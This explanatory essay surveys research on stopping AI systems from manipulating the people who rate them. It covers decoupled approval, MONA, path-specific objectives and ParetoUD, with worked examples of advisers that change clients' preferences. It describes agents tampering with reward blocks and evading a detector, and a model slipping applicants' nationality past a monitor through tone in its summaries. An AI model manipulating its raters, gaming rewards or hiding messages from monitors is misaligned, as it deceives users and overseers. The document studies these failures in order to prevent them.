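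The formula scores only the forecast, though. An adviser that gave honest odds and then talked the client into a love of studying would earn as much as the candid adviser. Training on facts removes the reward for false promises and neither rewards nor penalizes changing the person, as long as the AI can't bring about the fact by doing so. That condition fails for a forecast like "You will be glad you took the course", which the adviser can make come true by changing the client.

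Forecasts about the outside world can also affect what they predict once people read them, and Turtel and colleagues did not test their method with such feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes one proposed safeguard, the counterfactual oracle, in which the developer trains only on answers that no supervisor has read. This could work for an election forecast but not for advice, because advice that nobody reads has no outcome.

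### Who reports the outcome?

Judges of real outcomes depend on someone to tell them what happened. If the AI sends the follow-up messages, it can choose whom to ask. Suppose an adviser's clients would rate it 4.5 in 40% of cases and 2 in the rest, an average of 3. If all the satisfied clients report back but only one in six of the others do, the reported average is 4, higher than the candid adviser's 3.5. This could happen without anyone lying, if the adviser tends to write to clients when things are going well.

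The developer can prevent much of this by choosing which clients to follow up before anyone knows the results, and by contacting them without going through the AI. Missing answers also need attention, because an adviser could discourage unhappy clients from replying.

An adviser can also make promises that nobody can check. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver can't settle confidently. This doesn't reward evasion in their setup, because the forecaster doesn't choose the questions. But an adviser chooses what to promise, so if the developer discarded unclear cases, "you will grow as a person" would be a safer promise than "you will earn more". Giving unclear promises a low fixed score may solve this. Afifi and colleagues do something similar when their model submits no forecast. They give it a score of 0.55, well below the 0.75 it could always get by saying 50%.

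### A reward model frozen before the conversation

Developers can also learn a person's standard before the AI has had any chance to affect it. They collect the person's judgements, fit a reward model to them, freeze it and train the AI on its scores, perhaps over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues treat this as close to the initial-reward objective:

Initial reward = sum over all steps t of R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

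The initial-reward objective uses θ0, the person's standard at the start, in place of the final-reward objective's θH. The adviser who changes the client's standard therefore gains nothing from the client's later enthusiasm.

But freezing a reward model doesn't give it any information about outcomes. If it was trained on the client's immediate ratings, it will still give the deceptive adviser 4.5. To rate the candid adviser higher, it has to score what happened to the client's job and savings instead of how the conversation sounded. The client may never have judged lives like these, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and training can steer the AI toward cases where the reward model extrapolates badly.

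A reward model also tends to combine judgements that many people made at different times and in different moods. Carroll and colleagues note that the resulting standard may not be any one person's. The AI still cannot change this standard, but it is a doubtful guide to what this particular client wanted.

A related method, current reward function optimisation, learns both a reward model and a model of how the world responds to the AI's actions. Uesato and colleagues explain that the AI then trains entirely inside these two models, so its trial runs can't directly tamper with the reward model. The AI may still learn a strategy in training that changes a real person after release.

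### Rating an action the AI did not take

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, start from a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied. Such an assistant could learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. Their solution, decoupled approval, separates the action that affects the user from the action that the user rates:

1. The AI draws two actions from its current policy, independently of each other.
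2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor says how much they approve of the other.
4. Training makes the rated action more or less likely, according to the approval it received.

Suppose that the action the AI carries out puts the supervisor in a mood to add c to every rating. Ordinary training credits the extra c to the action that caused it. With decoupled approval, the c goes to whichever action the supervisor happens to be rating, so no action gains on any other. If k is the rated action and δ is the approval it deserves, the average training update is

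average of (δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes action k more likely in situation s. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, that factor averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy. The rated action is independent of the one that produced c, so the part of the update containing c also averages to zero.

The test used a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent could push the blocks to raise its own score.

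| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Most of the reduction came from an earlier step, in which the agent learned from the supervisor's approval of each action instead of adding up rewards over time. With that change, it stopped going out of its way to find blocks to push. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

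A person whose values have changed differs a lot from a pair of blocks. A good mood might raise every rating by the same amount, but a new love of studying raises the ratings of some advice and lowers those of other advice. Uesato and colleagues call actions that specifically raise their own approval "self-aggrandizing", and their proof doesn't cover them.

The three advisers show what could happen. Suppose one AI can give either candid or altering advice, and that it gives altering advice with probability q. An unaltered client who foresees the results gives candid advice 3.5 and altering advice 2. An altered client gives altering advice 4.5 and candid advice, which is all about pay, only 2.5. With decoupled approval, the average ratings are

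Altering advice: 4.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2.5q

Candid advice: 2.5q + 3.5(1 − q) = 3.5 − q

Advice that alters the client scores higher if q is above about 0.43. An AI that rarely alters people therefore learns to do it even less, while one that often does learns to do it more. Under ordinary approval, advice that alters the client would score 4.5 against 3.5, so it would be favoured at any q. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate self-aggrandizing actions as long as these are rare, which fits this example. But the calculation assumes a new client each time. If the same client keeps giving the ratings, one successful alteration affects all later ratings.

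The bigger problem for advice is that the client rates an action that never happened, so there is no outcome to see. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor can judge long-term consequences accurately. In their experiments, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval. They acknowledge that people may find it harder to judge actions that the AI didn't take. A client who can't foresee the results would give the deceptive adviser 4.5. A developer could show the client a simulated outcome of the unused advice, but decoupled approval would then have the simulator's weaknesses too.

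### The would-be poet

Even a judge who knows the outcome and keeps the original standard can reward an AI for changing someone. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each further step −10.

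The initial-reward objective judges outcomes by the standard Derek had when he longed to be a poet. The assistant therefore does best by getting him to write and keeping him at it. His aversion is a side effect that doesn't benefit the assistant, but every best policy produces it, so there is an influence incentive. His misery would not count against the assistant, however bad it became.

Telling the judge more would be enough in many real cases, because what people say they want is rarely all they care about. If the original Derek would have cared about ending up miserable, a judge who assessed the full outcome by everything he cared about would mark the assistant down. This doesn't cover Derek as described, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Some people think an ambition is worth being unhappy for, and it isn't obvious that an assistant should refuse to help them. An assistant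 that keeps pushing after he has tried the life and wants to stop is much harder to defend.

An AI can also satisfy someone's original standard by changing them. In another example from the same paper, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which fully satisfies his original standard. But the man, now anxious and still missing his target, scores the result −5. If a developer scores an AI career adviser on its clients' pay, the adviser could similarly make them anxious about money.

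Judging Derek's life from the end doesn't protect him either. Under the final-reward objective, the assistant's best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop. The final judge is then once again the Derek who wants to be a poet, and he approves of all the poetry.

A fixed standard can also keep people as they are. Suppose the developer records Bob's standard when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The AI then does best by showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely and converting him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary case of this "reward lock-in", in which a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

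An AI may even work to prevent a change in preferences. In the cooking game described earlier, a player who enjoys only delivering soups might pick up an onion out of curiosity and start to enjoy that too. A robot that serves the player's first preferences can gain by blocking the onions, even when using them would have improved the player's score. A fixed standard gives protection but also causes lock-in, because it ignores every later standard, including the good ones.

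### Revising the standard away from the AI

Letting people update their criteria, by retraining the reward model every few months, might not be enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who is locked in may just ask to stay that way. A converted Bob would tell the developer he wants more conspiracy theories.

The AI could instead make a new plan at every step, judging the future by the person's current standard and ignoring the possibility that it will change. In Carroll and colleagues' examples, the assistant would still encourage Derek to become a poet but would stop once he disliked it, which removes the most objectionable part of its behaviour. It would start again if giving up poetry revived his ambition. The AI would not convert Bob to conspiracy theories, but it would keep showing them to him if he were already converted.

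Neither method shows where the new standard came from. A developer could let clients revise their criteria only after some weeks without the AI, with the old list in front of them and the chance to talk to people who know them. A break gives moods time to pass and stops an adviser's steady hints. Friends may point out that the client used to want something else. Perhaps most usefully, Derek could say that he has tried being a poet and no longer wants to be one.

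A break won't restore the client's old standard if the change has lasted. After a month alone, the altering adviser's client may love studying just as much, and would sincerely write that into the new list of criteria. If the new criteria apply to past advice, the adviser still gets 4.5. It would be safer to score each piece of advice by the criteria in force when the client asked for it. The adviser then gets 2 for the first year, whatever the client thinks later.

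Even under this rule, the adviser can gain from the client's revised criteria over a longer period. Suppose it stays with the client and its later advice earns 4.5 a year under those criteria, while a candid adviser earns 3.5 every year.

| Years with the client | Altering adviser's total | Candid adviser's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 10.5 |

By the third year, changing the client has increased the AI's total rating. This is again the real-time objective, under which converting Bob also became worthwhile at the third step. Revising the criteria away from the AI makes the revision harder for it to influence, but an AI trained on its total rating over several years can still benefit from a client who has become easier to please.

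The developer could avoid this by training on each year separately, so that later marks never count towards earlier advice. But then good influence would go unrewarded too. If the man in therapy revised his goals after a month away and chose to work forty hours a week, his therapist would get no credit for the year in which he figured out what he wanted.

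## Which designs remove the incentive to change the judge by other means?

When a developer trains an AI on each year separately, the AI loses credit for good influence. A forecast can restore some of that credit. Someone predicts whether today's therapy session will help the man work out what he wants, and the developer trains the therapist on that prediction without waiting for the outcome.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s that maximises

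r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the reward for the step itself, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

Suppose an adviser talks to a client once a month for a year, and in the first conversation it can hint that wanting money is shallow. The hint lowers its approval by 1 point, because an overseer who shares the client's original aims sees no use in it. But the hint also makes the client more lenient, so the client rates each of the eleven later conversations 0.2 points higher. Ordinary training favours the hint because the total gain of 2.2 exceeds the loss of 1, but MONA counts only the loss and so discourages it.

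Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now.

### Hidden messages in loan applications

In one of their experiments, a Google model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

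With ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. It called the gap between income and spending a healthy sign for a Welsh applicant, whom the rigged data favoured. For an English applicant with identical finances, it warned that the gap left very little to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply.

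The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but its first step earned no credit for the success of its second. It did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

MONA's main attraction is that it prevented the hidden message without anyone having to detect it. An adviser's hints resemble the slanted summaries because both make a later step score better. But the experiment's task had only two steps, and nobody's standard changed, so the result is better evidence for the general mechanism than for its use on human evaluators.

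### What the forecast can't see

Outcome-informed rating was meant to replace the evaluator's foresight, but MONA relies on that foresight again. An overseer who believes the deceptive adviser's promise of a promotion will rate the advice 4.5, and the later disappointment will never affect training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply.

They also discuss Liang's hindsight simulation. They accept that it addresses this kind of sycophancy, but expect forecasts, combined with other methods that help overseers spot deception, to be safer for AI systems that outperform people. The disagreement is partly about which failure is easier to fix. A careful overseer might catch a false promise in a single message, but would find it harder to see a plan spread over a year of harmless-looking messages.

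Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer's forecast could come from a prediction market or even a whole research project. For career advice, the overseer could also consult published figures on what graduates of the course earn, which would show that the promised promotion is unlikely. This gives the overseer some of the benefit of hindsight, drawn from other people's outcomes. Fitting the forecast to ratings from the AI's own past clients would be riskier, because those ratings include the effects of the AI's influence. Repeatedly retraining on predicted long-term results can also amount to long-term planning, as Carroll points out about recommenders.

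MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer predicting the value of each move would probably have marked it down. Similarly, an adviser that found an obscure but excellent route into a profession would get little reward for recommending it unless it could explain why the route works. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, but that its benefits would grow as monitoring became less reliable.

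A longer step would let the rating include more of the real outcome. But if a step lasts a year, the altering adviser can change the client during that time and receive the client's rating of 4.5 at the end. The step has to be long enough for the outcome to appear but too short for the person to change. A week may be suitable for a television, but there may be no suitable length for career advice, because the client can form a new standard before the pay rise is due.

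### From forecasts to simulated outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the overseer's approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Expected effect | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Very safe, but restrictive | No |
| Overseer predicts the action's value if the AI carries on | Quite safe, and often the best choice | Yes, in all three of their settings |
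| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | More strategies allowed, but the forecaster may approve of a trick | No |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulation | Unsafe if the AI can nudge the overseer | Yes, with a frozen model finishing the loan task |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary training | No |
| The AI finishes the task in the real world | Identical to ordinary training | Follows from the definition |

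In the test of simulated outcomes, a frozen model read the rewritten loan application and made the decision. The researchers based their approval on the result. The AI soon learned to slant its summaries again, and the frozen model responded to the slant without being trained to do so. An assistant could sway Liang's simulated customer in the same way, since that customer also reads what the assistant wrote before choosing.

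It is still a conjecture that safety falls steadily from one end of the range to the other. In the loan task, forecasts worked and simulated outcomes failed, but two points from one task aren't enough to establish a trend.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) set out to explore the range in another of the original settings, a small grid game in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. Heath replaced the exact approval signal with one learned from examples. The learned signal is the estimated chance that an action leads to the intended behaviour, minus the estimated chance that it leads to cheating.

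| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use results that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast but don't test it afresh. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that rarely manages to push a block into the hole has little chance to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach the agent anything. Heath didn't test approval based on simulated outcomes, and left the conjecture about steadily falling safety open.

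### How far ahead should the AI plan?

A developer can also compromise between MONA and ordinary training by counting real rewards for the next few steps and using a forecast for the rest. In the camera game, Farquhar and colleagues found that planning further ahead made cheating more likely. But when they added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, so a better forecast lets the developer have the agent plan less far ahead.

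Carroll and colleagues examine the horizon without adding a forecast. Their myopic objective scores only the next step, by the person's current standard:

Myopic reward = expected R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a longer horizon. The AI can discover forms of influence that take many steps. It also has more time to make up the reward it loses while influencing someone. For example, if each step is scored by the standard Bob holds at that step, converting him gives a net gain only from the third step on. But a longer horizon can also reveal harm that a short one misses, such as the disappointment that follows clickbait. Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

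These effects can combine so that influencing the person scores higher than leaving them alone only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed examples, influence loses the AI 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Over five steps, influence totals 4 points against 5 for leaving the person alone. Over six steps it totals 10 against 6, and over sixteen it totals 15 against 16. A developer who tested only horizons of five and sixteen steps would miss the incentive to influence the person at ten.

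Different kinds of influence can also take different lengths of time to increase an AI's reward. Lengthening a recommender's training horizon might stop it from using clickbait but lead it to encourage habitual use. Shortening the horizon is most useful when the developer knows which kind of influence to prevent and roughly how long it takes to increase reward.

### Ignoring one causal path

Another approach leaves the outcome in the score and removes only the part of it that comes through a change in the person. An adviser can affect the client's final rating in several ways:

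- advice → decisions → pay and savings → rating
- advice → standard → rating
- advice → standard → decisions → pay and savings → rating

Ordinary training on late ratings gives the adviser credit for all three. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving it credit only for paths that avoid a protected variable, here the client's standard. They use this for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The score for an action a is, up to a constant,

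Score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

U is the expected total reward, Z is the protected variable, and Z_ā is the value Z would have had if the AI had taken a default action ā. The world responds to what the AI did, while the person's standard develops as if the AI had taken the default action. If the default leaves the client's interest in pay unchanged, the altering adviser scores 2, which is the rating that no changed client can give.

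Their "barging" example shows how the calculation works. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is slow, and a person is standing on the short way. The agent can push the person into a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
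| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way, for a total of 10 points. If the person's position is the protected variable, every plan is scored as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing even after barging, so the agent's best choice is the long way, which earns 1 point.

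A penalty of 11 for barging would also work here, since the ordinary plan would then total −1. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt are thinking of cases where nobody knows what to penalise. Listing the preferences people shouldn't have is much harder than saying they shouldn't be in the river.

The agent has no reason to push the person, but it isn't trying to keep them dry either. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way, now that the person was out of its path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, but was only 0.9 with the penalty for barging included. An adviser trained this way could likewise change a client by accident and then make use of the change.

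Accidental change to the judge may even be the normal result of an AI doing its job well. The researchers also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Protecting users' preferences slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

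Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the variable is stable, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed unless something is trying to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions, but they don't know how to prove it. If the content that interests someone most also happens to radicalise them, a recommender could harm them without any incentive to change them.

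This approach keeps most of the benefit of hindsight if the developer protects only the client's standard. A false promise then still leads to a bad outcome and a low score. If the developer also protected the client's beliefs, the AI would get no credit for telling the client the truth, because the calculation would assume they had never learned it. The score also omits harm caused by a change in the protected variable. If a new love of studying led the client to borrow heavily, those debts wouldn't count.

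The practical difficulty is estimating Z_ā. Developers could simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the variable usually develops, or hold it at its current value, which gives much the same protection as freezing a reward model. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't in general measure the path-specific effect, because nobody can observe the same client both receiving the advice and developing as if they had not. Calculating it then requires a simulator or further causal assumptions.

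### Following the person's natural development

Carroll and colleagues consider a related objective that lets the standard develop but ignores the AI's contribution. They call it natural-shifts reward:

Sum over all steps t and standards θ of P(θ_t = θ | no action) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

The first factor is the probability that the person would hold standard θ at step t if the AI did nothing. Suppose that 20% of clients would come to love studying within a year anyway. The altering adviser, rated 2 by the original standard and 4.5 by the new one, scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.5. The candid adviser, rated 3.5 by the original standard and, as calculated earlier, 2.5 by the new one, scores 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.3. Persuading more clients to love studying wouldn't change the 20%.

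This reduces lock-in. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy thoughts on his own, his therapy chatbot has to take that into account. But the chatbot gets no extra reward for helping him question them sooner. The objective also fails to protect Derek, the would-be poet. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still does best by keeping him writing after he has come to hate it.

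A stricter version forbids influence altogether. It maximises the real-time reward

Sum over all steps t of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

subject to the constraint

P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | policy) = P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | no action)

One design restricts the AI to policies that leave the person's standards developing exactly as they would have without it. This protects Derek and Bob, and it prevents accidental changes as well as those the AI has an incentive to cause. It would also rule out the therapist who helped a man care less about work, and perhaps a good teacher. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing.

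Both objectives can in principle keep the benefit of hindsight, because they can use everything that happened. But the developer must know how a person would judge the same events by standards that person may never hold. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many people, assuming that two people in the same state of mind judge alike. Someone who already loves studying could then show how the client would rate the year if they came to love it too. The ratings would have to come from people who know the full outcome and whom this AI hasn't influenced.

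### Acting only when every standard agrees

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that permits influence when nobody the person might become would object. They call it ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π when standard θ scores every step. A policy is allowed only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action), for every standard θ the person could reach

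The AI must choose an allowed policy that no other allowed policy beats. One policy beats another if it is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore lets the AI encourage either career, but doesn't determine which one.

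Bob's two standards disagree, and the original Bob vetoes conversion however much the converted Bob would enjoy it. Diana's scores match his, so the AI can't nudge her to exercise either. Inaction always passes the test because it is never worse than itself, and in cases like these it is the only option that passes.

The client's case shows how easily this can happen. The table adds ratings for receiving no advice. It also adds a third standard, under which a steady job with free evenings is all a person should want.

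| Standard | No advice | Candid advice | Altering advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Love of studying | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Contentment with the present job | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |

If the client could reach only the first two standards, ParetoUD would allow the candid advice and forbid the altering advice, as we want. If the AI could also talk the client into the third standard, ParetoUD would forbid the candid advice too, even if the AI had no intention of doing so. A more persuasive AI can bring about more standards, and any of them could rule out advice that the others allow. ParetoUD may therefore be most restrictive for the systems that could help the most.

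The rule does prevent one mistake that real-time scoring can make. Suppose a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0 before being changed, then gives inaction 25 and influence 20 afterwards. Inaction scores higher by both standards. But over two steps, influencing the person and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 25 = 25, while inaction throughout scores 5 + 5 = 10. Real-time scoring favours the influence because the changed person gives higher marks to everything. ParetoUD never compares one standard's marks with another's, so it forbids the influence.

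ParetoUD can still allow change that leaves someone worse off by their own account. In the example of the man who drinks too little water, Carroll and colleagues find that it permits the AI to make him anxious about dehydration. The course of events in which he drinks more ranks higher by every standard, so ParetoUD does not rule it out. The model cannot directly express a preference about which standard to hold, such as "I would rather not become an anxious person", which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation.

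### What would the person be like without the AI?

Natural-shifts reward, the no-influence constraint and ParetoUD all compare the AI's behaviour with inaction, and a path-specific score needs a default action. For some systems, it is hard to say what inaction would be. A news feed has to show something, and a chatbot that refuses to answer a worried user still affects that user. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks posts by votes might show it, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

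The comparison gets harder once most people use AI every day. One option is to imagine switching off only the system in question. But if ten popular chatbots all encourage people to see money as shallow, switching off one may change very little, since its users would hear the same thing from the other nine. Each company could then truthfully report that its product had almost no influence.

Imagining a world without any AI avoids that problem, but such a world is hard to observe. People who still avoid AI probably differ in other ways from those who use it, and someone who has used chatbots since childhood has no earlier self to compare with. Life without AI may also include a bad adviser or none, so it isn't a neutral ideal.

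A plain version of the same assistant is easier to study. The developer can randomly assign some users to it and see how their standards develop, which gives the group-level probabilities that natural-shifts reward requires. Random assignment can't show how any one user's standards would have developed, so it doesn't provide everything a path-specific score requires. Someone also has to decide what counts as plain. If the plain version makes people more attached to chatbots, the comparison will treat that added attachment as natural. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included both a neutral chatbot and a group with no assigned conversations, and comparing them helps show the neutral chatbot's effect.

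Even then, detecting small changes takes large samples. If 20% of people using the plain version came to love studying, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, at the usual 5% false-positive rate. The no-influence constraint allows no difference at all, and no sample can establish that there is none. A developer who wanted to use the constraint would have to decide how much change to tolerate, and in which standards.
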